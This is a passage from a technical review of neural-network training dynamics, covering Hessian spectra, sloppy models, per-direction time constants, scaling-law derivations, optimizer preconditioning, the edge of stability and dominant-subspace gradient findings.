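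The results for small networks are exact, but extending them to ordinary networks is harder because photographs and text have no obvious symmetric arrangement nearby. Arjevani proposes that training can create approximate symmetries among the classes in a network's hidden features. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the eigenvalues for the last layers formed narrow bands when Arjevani measured distances between parameters in a way that respects such a symmetry. The bands broke up into clusters under the usual measure of distance. The result is promising, but it covers only some layers of one small network, and the extensions to larger architectures are so far mostly sketches.

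The explanation also requires the network to be close enough to the symmetric arrangement. Changing a matrix can shift each eigenvalue by as much as the size of the change. If the change is larger than the gaps between the original eigenvalues, we can no longer tell which repeated eigenvalue each outlier came from. Symmetry therefore explains how many eigenvalues belong together better than it explains a smooth tail over many powers of ten.

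### Sloppy models and sloppy data

Smoothness gives a simpler explanation of the spread in scientific models, because it confines their possible predictions to a thin ribbon whatever the data are. Mao and colleagues call such models sloppy and contrast them with sloppy data. A large network's possible predictions are not confined in this way, since it can fit even random labels. Mao and colleagues therefore conclude that the low-dimensional behaviour of trained networks must come from the task.

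That conclusion holds for the set of possible predictions but is less certain for the Hessian. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through any ten points, yet its Hessian is the very sloppy Hilbert matrix, so some fits require enormous coefficients. Similarly, a network's architecture could make it much more sensitive to some parameter combinations than to others, even if the network can fit any labels.

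Mao and colleagues describe kernel methods as a case between the two extremes. These methods predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs, and their matrix of similarities plays the role that the input correlation matrix plays in linear regression. If the measure of similarity is smooth, the eigenvalues of this matrix can fall exponentially even when the inputs are not sloppy. Smoothness can therefore produce a sloppy spectrum in a very flexible model too. This may be relevant to *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), which found that networks followed low-dimensional paths through training even on non-sloppy inputs.

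Much of the spread must still come from the data, since the same architecture gives different spectra on different inputs and labels. Whitening the images while keeping their labels would be a cleaner test than drawing synthetic inputs. Because whitening is reversible, the images would keep the same information about their labels, but all their correlation eigenvalues would be equal. If the tail flattened, input correlations would be its main cause. If it remained, it would have to come from the labels, the architecture, or correlations that the network creates in its activations.

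Merging CIFAR-10's ten classes into two would test whether the classes produce the outliers. If they do, the number of outliers should fall, while a tail that comes from the images should change little. To test the effect of depth, one could train nonlinear networks of different depths on whitened inputs with equally strong targets and check whether the gap between clusters still grows in proportion to the number of layers.

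The networks trained on true and shuffled labels differ only in their labels, so comparing them provides another test. The correlation matrices of the activations and of the backpropagated errors could be measured separately in each layer. If mainly the activations differ between the networks, the labels change the spectrum through the features the network learns, whereas if mainly the errors differ, growing confidence becomes a more likely explanation.

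## How fast each direction is learned, and why training paths look alike

The wide spread of eigenvalues, whatever its cause, directly affects training. Gradient descent corrects errors along each direction at a rate proportional to the curvature, so it is fast along stiff directions and slow along sloppy ones. This explains much of the shape of loss curves and why optimizers that rescale the gradient are appealing. It also helps explain the odd experimental finding that very different networks pass through nearly the same sequence of predictions as they train.

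### A time constant for each direction

At each step, gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient from the parameters, where η is the learning rate. Near a minimum the excess loss is ½ Σ λᵢcᵢ², where cᵢ is the distance from the minimum along eigendirection i, so the slope along that direction is λᵢcᵢ. One step therefore turns cᵢ into (1 − ηλᵢ)cᵢ, and after t steps

cᵢ(t) = (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ cᵢ(0).

The other directions play no part. If ηλᵢ is small, the factor is close to e^(−ηλᵢt), and the error shrinks to about 37% of its size every 1/(ηλᵢ) steps. This number of steps is the direction's time constant. The formula holds for any η, but errors shrink steadily only if η is at most 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the sharpness. (Above 2/λ₁, the error in the stiffest direction grows.)

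With the learning rate η set to 1, five directions with eigenvalues 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 have time constants of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. If every error starts at 1, the excess loss starts at 0.56, drops to 0.046 after one step and reaches 0.0011 after 100 steps. By then 99.8% of the excess loss has gone, so training would seem nearly over to someone watching the loss, but the errors in the two sloppiest directions are still at 90% and 99% of their original size.

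Raising the learning rate doesn't solve this, because the stiffest direction limits how high it can go. The sloppiest direction therefore needs at least about λ₁/λ_min steps, the condition number of the Hessian. For the polynomial with ten coefficients, that is about 10¹³ steps. A network with a similarly wide spectrum must reach a low loss while its parameters barely move along the sloppiest directions.

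The same calculation works for predictions. For linear regression on n examples, Mao and colleagues collect the errors on all the training examples in a vector r, which obeys

r(t) = (I − ηK)ᵗ r(0),

where K is the n × n matrix with entries xᵢ·xⱼ/n. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Hessian. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the examples, or mode, that fades at its own rate. In a nonlinear network, the gradients of the output on examples i and j take the place of xᵢ and xⱼ, and K is then called the empirical neural tangent kernel. It changes during training, and the time constants change with it.

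### From time constants to loss curves

When many modes fade at different rates, the total loss can follow a power law even though each mode's share of it falls exponentially. Number the modes from the stiffest down. Suppose that λₖ falls as k⁻ᵃ and that mode k's initial share of the loss falls as k⁻ᵇ, with b above 1 so that the total stays finite. After t steps, modes with ηλₖt well above 1 have faded, and modes with ηλₖt well below 1 have hardly changed. The border between them lies near

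k* = (ηt)^(1/a).

The remaining loss is roughly the sum of k⁻ᵇ over all k above k*, which is close to k*^(1−b)/(b − 1). Substituting for k* gives

L(t) ∝ t^(−(b−1)/a).

If a and b are both 2, a network trained for 100 times as many steps learns ten times as many modes, and its loss falls by a factor of ten. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) gives the same formula for the modes of the neural tangent kernel, but states that it does not verify the assumptions. A smaller a makes the loss fall faster because more modes have eigenvalues large enough to learn. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) describes this in terms of capacity, saying that the same target is easier for a model whose eigenvalues fall more slowly.

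With a sloppy spectrum the number of learned modes grows much more slowly. If λₖ = e^(−c(k−1)), the border lies near

k* = 1 + ln(ηt)/c,

which grows only as the logarithm of t. If each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, every tenfold increase in training adds a single mode. What this does to the loss depends on how the modes share it. If the shares fall as k⁻ᵇ, the loss falls as a power of ln t, which is extremely slow. If they fall geometrically, as e^(−dk), the remaining loss is roughly proportional to e^(−dk*), and therefore to t^(−d/c). That is a power law again, so a power-law loss curve does not imply a power-law spectrum.

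In *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2026) prove a version of this for a linear model trained on random features. They measure training by T, the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, which they call intrinsic time. The part of the loss left over from the initial error falls as T^(−q) exactly when the modes with eigenvalues below x hold a total share of the loss proportional to x^q, for small x. Individual eigenvalues and shares can be arbitrarily irregular as long as this total follows the power law. A power-law spectrum alone doesn't guarantee that the loss falls as a power of T. In one of their examples, λₖ = k^(−0.8), but the squared target weights fall as e^(−k), so the initial error fades faster than any power of T.

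The measured loss in that example still eventually falls as T^(−3/4) because of noise. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, so its gradient is slightly wrong, and the resulting errors also take time to fade. An error adds to the loss along mode k in proportion to λₖ². After a time T, the remaining loss from these errors is proportional to the sum of k^(−2a) over the modes not yet learned, which scales as T^(−(2−1/a)). For a = 0.8, this gives T^(−3/4).

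### Tests on language models

A direct test would track which modes a network is learning at each moment, but the kernel of a language model is too large to diagonalize repeatedly. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that takes less computation, called spectral position. It is a weighted average of the kernel's eigenvalues, each divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Each mode's weight is its share of the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. If a kernel has two modes with fractions 0.9 and 0.1 and the squared gradient is split equally between them, the spectral position is 0.5. It falls to 0.1 once the network has learned the stiffer mode. Spectral position equals the squared length of the parameter gradient divided by two quantities that can be calculated from per-example gradients, so it can be measured without computing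 the kernel.

Nikolaou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models of various sizes on short stories and on small images, which the models had to predict pixel by pixel. Spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in small models but kept falling in larger ones. The spectral account predicts this, because models learn the stiff modes early and larger models get further into the tail.

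However, the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues grew about tenfold during training, which partly made up for the weakness of the modes still to be learned. When the researchers froze every layer except the last, the sum stayed constant. Because the kernel can change, fixed time constants are only an approximation. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) argues that the spectrum at initialization cannot predict scaling laws for networks that learn features, and that the spectrum after training is the relevant one.

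Wang and colleagues tested their formula for loss curves on language models with 124 million and 300 million parameters, trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. In their theory, the ratio of batch size to learning rate controls the noise, so lowering the learning rate should have the same effect as raising the batch size. Runs whose ratios followed the same path nearly coincided when plotted against intrinsic time. After the group fitted the formula's seven parameters to a run whose learning rate dropped in steps, it accurately predicted the loss curve of a run with a different schedule.

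The fits also gave the exponent 2 − 1/a, which was 1.017, 0.952 and 0.995 on three text collections. These values correspond to a between 0.95 and 1.02. Meterez and colleagues had measured almost the same value of a, 0.96, directly from the spectrum of the Gauss–Newton matrix of a different language model. Their exponent for the full Hessian, 0.65, would make 2 − 1/a equal to 0.46. The match with the Gauss–Newton value is encouraging, but the models and optimizers differed, and the individual parameters of a seven-parameter fit to a smooth curve tend to be sloppy. The successful prediction of a new schedule is stronger evidence than the exponents.

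Some evidence also links slowly falling eigenvalues to fast learning. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, measured the covariance of a language model's activations early in training and compared runs with different batch sizes. Runs whose covariance spectrum had a flatter tail later needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The rank correlation within each family of models averaged 0.97 for 12-layer models and 0.95 for models with 36 or 48 layers, the largest of which had 3.57 billion parameters. However, each family contains only a handful of batch sizes, and the relation was weak or inconsistent in the early and middle layers. Runs with equal loss also had clearly different spectra.

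### A power law from growing confidence

A power law can also arise without a spread of eigenvalues. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a single layer that turns 32 inputs into probabilities for 128 outputs, using softmax and cross-entropy. This "student" layer is trained to match a "teacher" layer with large weights, which puts nearly all the probability on one output. The student's weights soon reach the right proportions, and after that they mostly have to grow.

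Let β be the typical size of the student's scores. The student is unsure only where the two best scores nearly tie, and the fraction of inputs for which this happens is proportional to 1/β. The loss is therefore about C/β for some constant C, and its slope has size C/β². Gradient descent then raises β at a rate proportional to 1/β², which gives β ∝ t^(1/3) and

L ∝ t^(−1/3).

The curvature of C/β is its second derivative, 2C/β³, which falls in proportion to 1/t. The time constant is therefore always 1.5 times as long as the training so far. One direction that keeps getting sloppier thus produces the kind of curve that otherwise takes many directions of fixed curvature. The curvature falls, again, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as confidence grows.

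Liu and colleagues fitted a power of intrinsic time plus a constant to the losses of the Pythia models at successive checkpoints. The exponents were close to one third for every model size, and OLMo models gave similar results. The exponent depends heavily on whether the fit includes the constant. An influential early fit assumed that the loss could fall to zero and gave an exponent of 0.095, while a later one that allowed for the unpredictability of text gave 0.28.

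The evidence from inside the models is more mixed. The spread of the scores in Pythia models at first grew with an exponent near one third, as the theory requires, but then stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress to rotation of the weights. Their solvable theory does not cover this rotation, though it happened in some of their simulations.

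In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes, in which neither the nodes nor the steps between them have power-law frequencies. The loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, and a power law fitted about 24 times better than an exponential, measured by squared error. This is strong evidence against the popular idea that scaling laws come simply from the power laws of natural language, such as those in word frequencies. It counts less against the spectral account, because the theorem of Wang and colleagues does not need power-law data. The exponent was about 0.75, so softmax and cross-entropy do not produce an exponent of one third on every task.

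Language models may well combine the two mechanisms. Training the same model with squared error would help separate them, because growing confidence could no longer flatten the loss. If the exponent stayed near one third, it would have to come from the spectrum.

### Preconditioning

An optimizer can change the time constants by multiplying the gradient by a matrix P before each step, which is called preconditioning. Each step then multiplies the errors by I − ηPH instead of I − ηH, so the eigenvalues of PH determine the speed of learning.

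Newton's method uses the inverse of the Hessian as the preconditioner P. PH is then the identity matrix, so every direction has the time constant 1/η, and with η = 1 a single step reaches the minimum of a quadratic loss. However, inverting a huge matrix takes a lot of computation. In directions of negative curvature, the method also divides the slope by a negative eigenvalue, which reverses the step and moves the optimizer uphill.

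The Levenberg–Marquardt method avoids this by inverting G + μI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix and μ is a positive number called the damping. Where G and H agree, the time constant of a direction becomes (λ + μ)/(ηλ). Directions with λ well above μ take about 1/η steps, as in Newton's method, while those with λ well below μ take about μ/(ηλ), as in gradient descent with a higher learning rate. For the five directions from before, with η = 1 and μ = 0.01, the slowest takes about 100 steps instead of 10,000.

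| Eigenvalue | Gradient descent | Levenberg–Marquardt (μ = 0.01) | Division by √λ | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 11 | 32 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 101 | 100 | 1 |

Natural gradient descent inverts the Fisher matrix, which equals G for the usual losses, so with damping it is the same as the Levenberg–Marquardt method. But it is motivated differently, as taking the small step that lowers the loss the most for a given change in the model's predicted distributions. That step does not depend on the choice of parameters.

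Adam divides each parameter's update by the root mean square of its recent gradients. The fourth column of the table shows how this can change the time constants if each eigendirection lies along one parameter and noise dominates the gradient. In a model that matches its data, the variance of the noise along a direction is proportional to λ, so Adam in effect divides by √λ. The time constants become proportional to 1/√λ, and the ratio of the longest to the shortest falls from 10,000 to 100.

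When eigendirections mix parameters, Adam can lose this advantage. In the two-parameter example, the diagonal entries of the Hessian are equal, so Adam divides both parameters' steps by about the same number, and the time constants still differ by a factor of 10,000.

The eigendirections may also turn during training. Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026), in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, followed the stiffest eigendirection of small image classifiers for 100,000 steps. It gradually settled under stochastic gradient descent, but under Adam it kept turning until it was almost unrelated to where it had pointed earlier, and only about ten of the network's roughly 90,000 parameters dominated it. Part of the turning could come from stiff directions swapping order in stiffness, which would leave the space they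 span unchanged. Even so, a formula that gives each direction a fixed time constant is less trustworthy for Adam than for plain gradient descent.

Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each layer's gradient, usually averaged over recent steps, as a matrix. It keeps the matrix's singular directions but sets all the singular values to 1, so every direction gets a step of the same size however weak its gradient. The error then shrinks by a fixed amount per step instead of a fixed percentage, so training time depends more on the distance to the target than on the curvature. Unlike Adam, Muon can handle directions that mix parameters within a layer, but it doesn't account for the links between layers.

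### The price of dividing by small eigenvalues

If Newton's method makes all directions equally fast, why not come as close to it as possible? The main objection, apart from cost, is noise. In regression with label noise of variance σ², a gradient computed from B examples has an error along eigendirection i with variance σ²λᵢ/B. Newton's method divides this error by λᵢ, and the parameters move by a random amount of typical size

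σ/√(Bλᵢ).

With σ = 1 and B = 100, this is 0.1 for an eigenvalue of 1 and 10 for an eigenvalue of 0.0001. A full Newton step in effect refits the model to the current batch, and 100 examples provide very little information about the sloppiest combination of parameters.

Large random displacements in only a few sloppy directions would do little harm, but the displacement raises the loss by σ²/(2B) in every direction, stiff or sloppy. With many small steps of size η, the increase in loss from noise settles at about ησ²/(4B) per direction for Newton's method and ησ²λᵢ/(4B) for gradient descent. The total increase is proportional to the number of directions for Newton's method and to the sum of their eigenvalues for gradient descent. In the example, these are 5 and 1.11. The difference is much larger in a network with millions of nearly flat directions.

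Damping with μ = 0.01 reduces the random displacement in the sloppiest direction from 10 to 0.1, but convergence in that direction then takes about 100 steps instead of one. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, because the parameters have barely moved along directions with eigenvalues well below 1/(ηt), whether in response to signal or noise. Damping also limits the effect of errors in the estimated eigenvalues. Without it, an estimate that is ten times too small makes the step ten times too long.

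Rescaling also changes how noise depends on the optimizer's settings. Wang and colleagues found that runs with Muon nearly coincide when they have the same B/η², where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate, whereas runs with plain gradient descent need the same B/η. This is probably because the noise in a gradient is proportional to 1/√B. When noise dominates, normalizing the gradient divides it by an amount proportional to 1/√B, which has the same effect as using a learning rate of η√B. The ratio of batch size to this effective learning rate is √B/η, the square root of B/η².

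### Training paths in prediction space

Optimizers and architectures change the time constants, so they could also send networks along very different training paths. The largest test of this is *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. The researchers trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, using fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and vision transformers. They used three optimizers and varied the batch size, learning rate, regularization and random starting point. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 models.

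The weights of a transformer and a convolutional network have no common coordinates, but their predictions do. Each model assigns ten probabilities to each of 50,000 training images, which makes it a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The researchers measured the distance between models p and q on one image as

−ln Σ √(p_c q_c),

where the sum runs over the classes c, and averaged this Bhattacharyya distance over the images. It is zero for identical predictions. The distance from a model to the correct labels is half its cross-entropy loss. An untrained network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 is therefore about 1.15 away from them.

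Mao and colleagues examined the shape of this cloud of points with a relative of principal component analysis that works from pairwise distances. Its full set of coordinates reproduces the distances exactly, though some coordinates subtract from the squared distance instead of adding to it. The explained stress, which is the share of the distance structure that the leading coordinates preserve, was about 71% for two dimensions, 76% for three and 98% for fifty. The importance of successive dimensions fell roughly geometrically, as in a hyper-ribbon.

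Some of this similarity is guaranteed because nearly all networks start close to equal probabilities and finish close to the correct labels. The first coordinate mostly represents the remaining distance to those labels. The measure also gives large distances the most weight, so it can obscure subtle differences between well-trained models.

The middle of training is more informative. Networks that had first memorized random labels soon joined the common path when trained on the true ones. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but got further in the same number of steps. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimizer. The researchers suggest that networks tend to fit the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. On test images, where networks need not agree at the end of training, three dimensions still explained 63% of the stress and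 fifty explained 95%, although architectures differed more.

All the training paths differ from the shortest route between equal probabilities and the correct labels, along which every image improves at the same rate. The researchers identify this route with natural gradient descent. The same few dimensions also capture most of this route, so the researchers conclude that ordinary gradient descent does not make the paths low-dimensional. This evidence is weak because they computed the route without training a network along it, and because it has the same endpoints as the other paths.

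### What controls the dimension of the paths

To explain why training paths look alike, Mao and colleagues study linear regression, where the formula r(t) = (I − ηK)ᵗ r(0) gives the whole path. They assume sloppy data, with the eigenvalues of K falling as e^(−c(i−1)). The true weights are random with standard deviation σ_*, and each run starts from random weights with standard deviation σ_w. They apply principal component analysis to the errors of many runs at every step from the start to step T. Apart from a correction for the average, the result is the sum of two parts.

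One part comes from the targets, which all runs share. If the initial weights were zero, every run would follow the same curve, along which each mode decays exponentially. Exponentials with similar rates look alike, as with the mixed radioactive elements, so this curve stays close to a low-dimensional space. Mao and colleagues prove that its variance falls at least geometrically from one dimension to the next. If the largest eigenvalue of K is a million times the smallest, their bound falls by a factor of about 1.9 for every two dimensions, and in their experiments the variance typically fell about twice as fast.

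The other part comes from the random starting weights. Runs start further apart in stiff modes than in sloppy ones, but the difference shrinks sooner in stiff modes, and the two effects cancel. All learned modes therefore contribute about equally, while unlearned modes contribute less the smaller their eigenvalues are. The number of learned modes is about ln(2ηT)/c. With η = 1 and c = 0.5, this gives 15 modes after 1,000 steps and 29 after a million.

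Three quantities thus control the dimension of the training manifold: the ratio σ_*/σ_w, the number of steps T, and the decay rate c. When σ_*/σ_w is large, the shared curve dominates and all runs look alike. Above a ratio of about 9, fewer than three dimensions capture 95% of the variance over a broad range of conditions. Longer training lets the random starts spread the runs over more modes. Sloppier data, with a higher c, leave fewer modes within reach but also weaken the bound on the shared curve, so the dimension does not always fall as c rises. Noise from small batches has much the same effect as more varied starting weights.

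The analysis also suggests why different architectures follow similar training paths. Mao and colleagues extend it to several models with different kernels and find that the combined paths stay low-dimensional if the eigenvalues of every kernel fall quickly. The theory assumes squared error and fixed kernels, so it applies to real networks only by analogy. The best support for the analogy is that linear models trained on CIFAR-10 trace out a manifold much like that of deep networks. Coordinates computed from the linear models alone preserve the distances among all the models almost as well as coordinates computed from the full set.

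### Similar predictions, different weights

The weights can still follow different paths. The same researchers found that a few principal components could not describe the weights of networks with identical architectures and different random starting points. The share of variance that the leading components explained fell in proportion to the number of starting points, as one would expect if each network's weights moved in a different set of directions.

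Two networks can be at the same point in prediction space and still differ in sharpness. For example, a network with output w₁w₂x makes the same predictions at w₁ = w₂ = 1 as at w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1. For an input of 1, its sharpness, measured by the nonzero eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, the time constant is 50 steps in the first case and about one step in the second. Movement along sloppy directions also barely changes the predictions, so a plot of training paths in prediction space cannot show how far the weights have moved.

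A low-dimensional path in the weights doesn't imply a low-dimensional path in the predictions either. The weights can stay within a plane while the predictions move through many dimensions, because the same small weight change can shift the predictions in different directions depending on the current weights.

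## Large steps, and where the loss actually falls

Time constants describe gradient descent with small steps. Networks usually train with larger steps, which make errors along the stiffest directions oscillate instead of shrinking smoothly. The oscillation keeps the gradient large in those directions without lowering the loss, which has led to a dispute about which directions in parameter space account for the fall in loss.

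Each step multiplies the error along eigendirection i by 1 − ηλᵢ, so the error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. For a positive eigenvalue, this requires

λᵢ < 2/η.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on curvature is 200. At a curvature of 100, one step removes the error completely. Above 100, the error changes sign at every step. It halves each time at 150, keeps its size at 200, and grows by half at 250. On an exactly quadratic loss, a single direction above the limit makes training diverge, however many sloppy directions there are.

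### The edge of stability

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues studied full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set. They found that sharpness typically rose during training until it reached 2/η, and called this progressive sharpening. Sharpness then hovered around 2/η without training diverging. The loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability and found it across architectures, data sets and loss functions. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a typical example, a small image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.5, whose sharpness levelled off near 4.

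The largest outlier in a trained network's spectrum therefore depends on the learning rate as well as on the data. A learning rate ten times smaller allows ten times the sharpness, if training lasts long enough to reach it.

Researchers are still looking for a general explanation of progressive sharpening, but the chain of L equal weights shows one way it can happen. The curvature of the chain is Ls²⁻²ᐟᴸ, where s is its overall strength. If training raises s from 0.1 to 1 in a chain of four weights, the curvature rises from 0.13 to 4.

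The quadratic approximation cannot explain why training survives at the edge, because it treats the curvature as constant. Suppose instead that u measures the position across a valley, v measures the position along its floor, and the loss is

L = h(v) + ½λ(v)u².

Here h(v) is the height of the floor, which descends as v increases, and λ(v) is the curvature of the walls, which rises as the valley narrows with v. While λ(v) is below 2/η, u shrinks towards zero and v follows the floor downhill. Once λ(v) exceeds 2/η, u changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. The slope along v is h′(v) + ½λ′(v)u², and its second term pushes v back towards the wider part of the valley. When u is large enough, this push outweighs the descent of the floor, λ(v) drops below 2/η, and u shrinks again. Alex Damian and colleagues called this feedback self-stabilization in 2023. It is a third-order effect because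 it depends on how the curvature changes with v.

The network with output w₁w₂x goes through the same process in a few steps. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) started the weights near w₁ = 1.6, w₂ = 0.4, with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.95. The curvature across the valley was 2.74, above the limit of 2.11. The loss rose from 0.064 to 0.66 within two steps, and the weights then settled where the curvature was 2.01.

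Later theories describe the average path instead of every oscillation. In the valley model, the two pushes on v balance when the average of u² is −2h′(v)/λ′(v). If the floor has several dimensions, the parameters can still descend in directions that do not raise the sharpness. In 2025, Cohen, Damian and colleagues described this averaged motion with a differential equation, the central flow. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow by separating three time scales. On the fastest, the position across the valley flips sign at each step, while the size of these swings changes much more slowly. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives another continuous-time model that also reproduces spikes in the loss and oscillations in sharpness.

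### Why sharpness can exceed the limit

Measured sharpness often sits slightly above 2/η. The reason is that the change in loss depends on the curvature along the actual step, which is generally lower than the sharpness. For a quadratic loss with gradient g, one step of gradient descent changes the loss by

ΔL = −η|g|²(1 − ηκ/2), with κ = gᵀHg/|g|².

The number κ is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by its direction's share of the squared gradient. At the edge of stability, the loss falls much more slowly than η|g|² per step, so the term in brackets must be close to zero on average, and κ must be close to 2/η. If part of the gradient lies in directions with curvature below 2/η, another part must lie in directions with curvature above 2/η to keep κ close to that value.

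Farid tested this on a one-layer transformer trained by full-batch gradient descent on sequences from a random Markov chain. The experiment used 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4 and three random seeds. In the 144 runs that did not diverge, the final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times 2/η, with a median of 1.07. Farid then computed the six largest eigenvalues at successive steps in 26 of these runs. Between two and six of them exceeded 2/η, but the curvature along the step equalled 2/η to within 0.2%. (Because the calculation stopped at six, more may have exceeded it in some runs.)

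The stiffest eigendirection also turned by a median of 86 degrees from one step to the next. Farid concludes that several directions of similar stiffness keep swapping order. The usual method of tracking sharpness starts from the previous step's eigendirection, so it blends these directions and underestimates sharpness. A sharpness slightly above 2/η therefore does not indicate that training is about to diverge.

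### Sharpness during language-model training

Measuring sharpness directly takes many Hessian-vector products, and the fast attention routines used to train language models often lack the second derivatives that exact products need. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute called critical sharpness. It equals 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the optimizer's current update direction would raise the loss. To find η_c, the method doubles or halves a trial learning rate until the loss after the step crosses its current value, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no gradients beyond the one training has already computed.

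For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, setting ΔL to zero in the formula above gives η_c = 2/κ, so critical sharpness equals κ. It can be much lower than the true sharpness if the gradient lies mostly in sloppy directions. Kalra and colleagues saw this in a four-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. With full-batch gradient descent, sharpness rose steadily from early on, but critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to 2/η when training reached the edge of stability. With batches of 500 or 5,000 images, both rose gradually from the start.

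The stability limit is different for AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Kalra and colleagues show that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, after Adam's rescaling of the parameters, must stay below

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁).

Here γ is the strength of the weight shrinkage, and β₁ is the fraction of its running gradient average that Adam keeps at each step. With the common value β₁ = 0.9 and a negligible γ, the limit is 38/η, nineteen times the limit for plain gradient descent. Gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel in the running average, so Adam takes much smaller steps along an oscillating direction. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) instead uses the sharpness without rescaling and adds a correction factor for how the optimizer combines past gradients.

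Kalra and colleagues trained 12-layer language models with about 100 million parameters on web text, using AdamW. The learning rate rose during a warm-up phase, stayed constant for most of training and then fell. The rescaled sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at the stability limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate fell. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern but stayed somewhat below the limit, as expected of an average over stiff and less stiff directions.

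They then measured critical sharpness at public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 4 trillion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a more selective mix. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start and then rose through both stages of training. This is the first evidence of progressive sharpening in a language model of that size.

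The evidence for the trend is good, but it does not establish that the model was at the edge of stability. The measurements used batches about 60 times smaller than the original training did, which changes the stability limit. Kalra and colleagues also had to reconstruct Adam's running averages because the originals were unavailable. The learning rate fell for most of training, which raises the limit, so a model at the edge should become sharper. But critical sharpness would also rise if the gradient merely turned towards stiffer directions, as it did in the image classifier.

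### A gradient confined to a few directions

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that the gradient concentrates in the stiffest directions. They trained image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. For a task with k classes, they took the k stiffest eigendirections, which span the dominant subspace, and used the full training set to measure the fraction of the gradient's squared length inside it. The fraction started small but rose quickly to nearly 1 in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and ResNet-18, so with ten classes, nearly the whole gradient lay in ten directions.

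They measured the cosine of the angle between g and Hg in a wider range of cases, because it is easier to compute. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.99 late in training, including in runs with random labels, with Adam and on a regression task. A high cosine is weaker evidence, because the cosine is also 1 if the gradient lies along a single sloppy eigendirection. They also found that the dominant subspace changed little after about the first hundred steps, while the space spanned by the next ten eigendirections changed quickly.

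From these findings they inferred that learning may happen mostly in the dominant subspace. To first order, a step lowers the loss by η|g|², so if nearly all of g lies in the dominant subspace, discarding the rest should barely slow training. They stated that this argument requires the linear approximation to hold.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the inference in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* by discarding one part of each update. They trained a three-layer fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a three-layer convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. All three used squared error and batches of 50. Their learning rates, 0.01 or 0.001, were small enough to keep sharpness below the edge of stability. The dominant subspace had ten dimensions for the image tasks and two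 for the sentences.

They ran ordinary SGD until the dominant part of the gradient averaged more than 95% of the gradient's length over recent steps, or about 90% of its squared length. From there they compared three runs. One continued with ordinary SGD, another kept only the part of each update in the dominant subspace, and the third kept only the part in the bulk subspace, which contains all the other directions. They recomputed the subspaces at every step.

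In the dominant-only runs, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. The bulk-only runs lowered the loss about as well as ordinary SGD, although they discarded most of each update. When the runs split, training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had much room to improve. Dominant-only training also failed with cross-entropy loss and in two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet8.

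Song and colleagues traced the alignment to batch noise in runs with small learning rates. When they switched the digit network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the dominant share of the gradient quickly fell to nearly zero, and it returned to nearly 1 when they switched the other way. Yet the two methods took the parameters along almost the same path. With a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch gradient descent also became aligned when sharpness reached 2/η. In that setting, dominant-only training still failed and bulk-only training still worked.

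### Why a large gradient can make no progress

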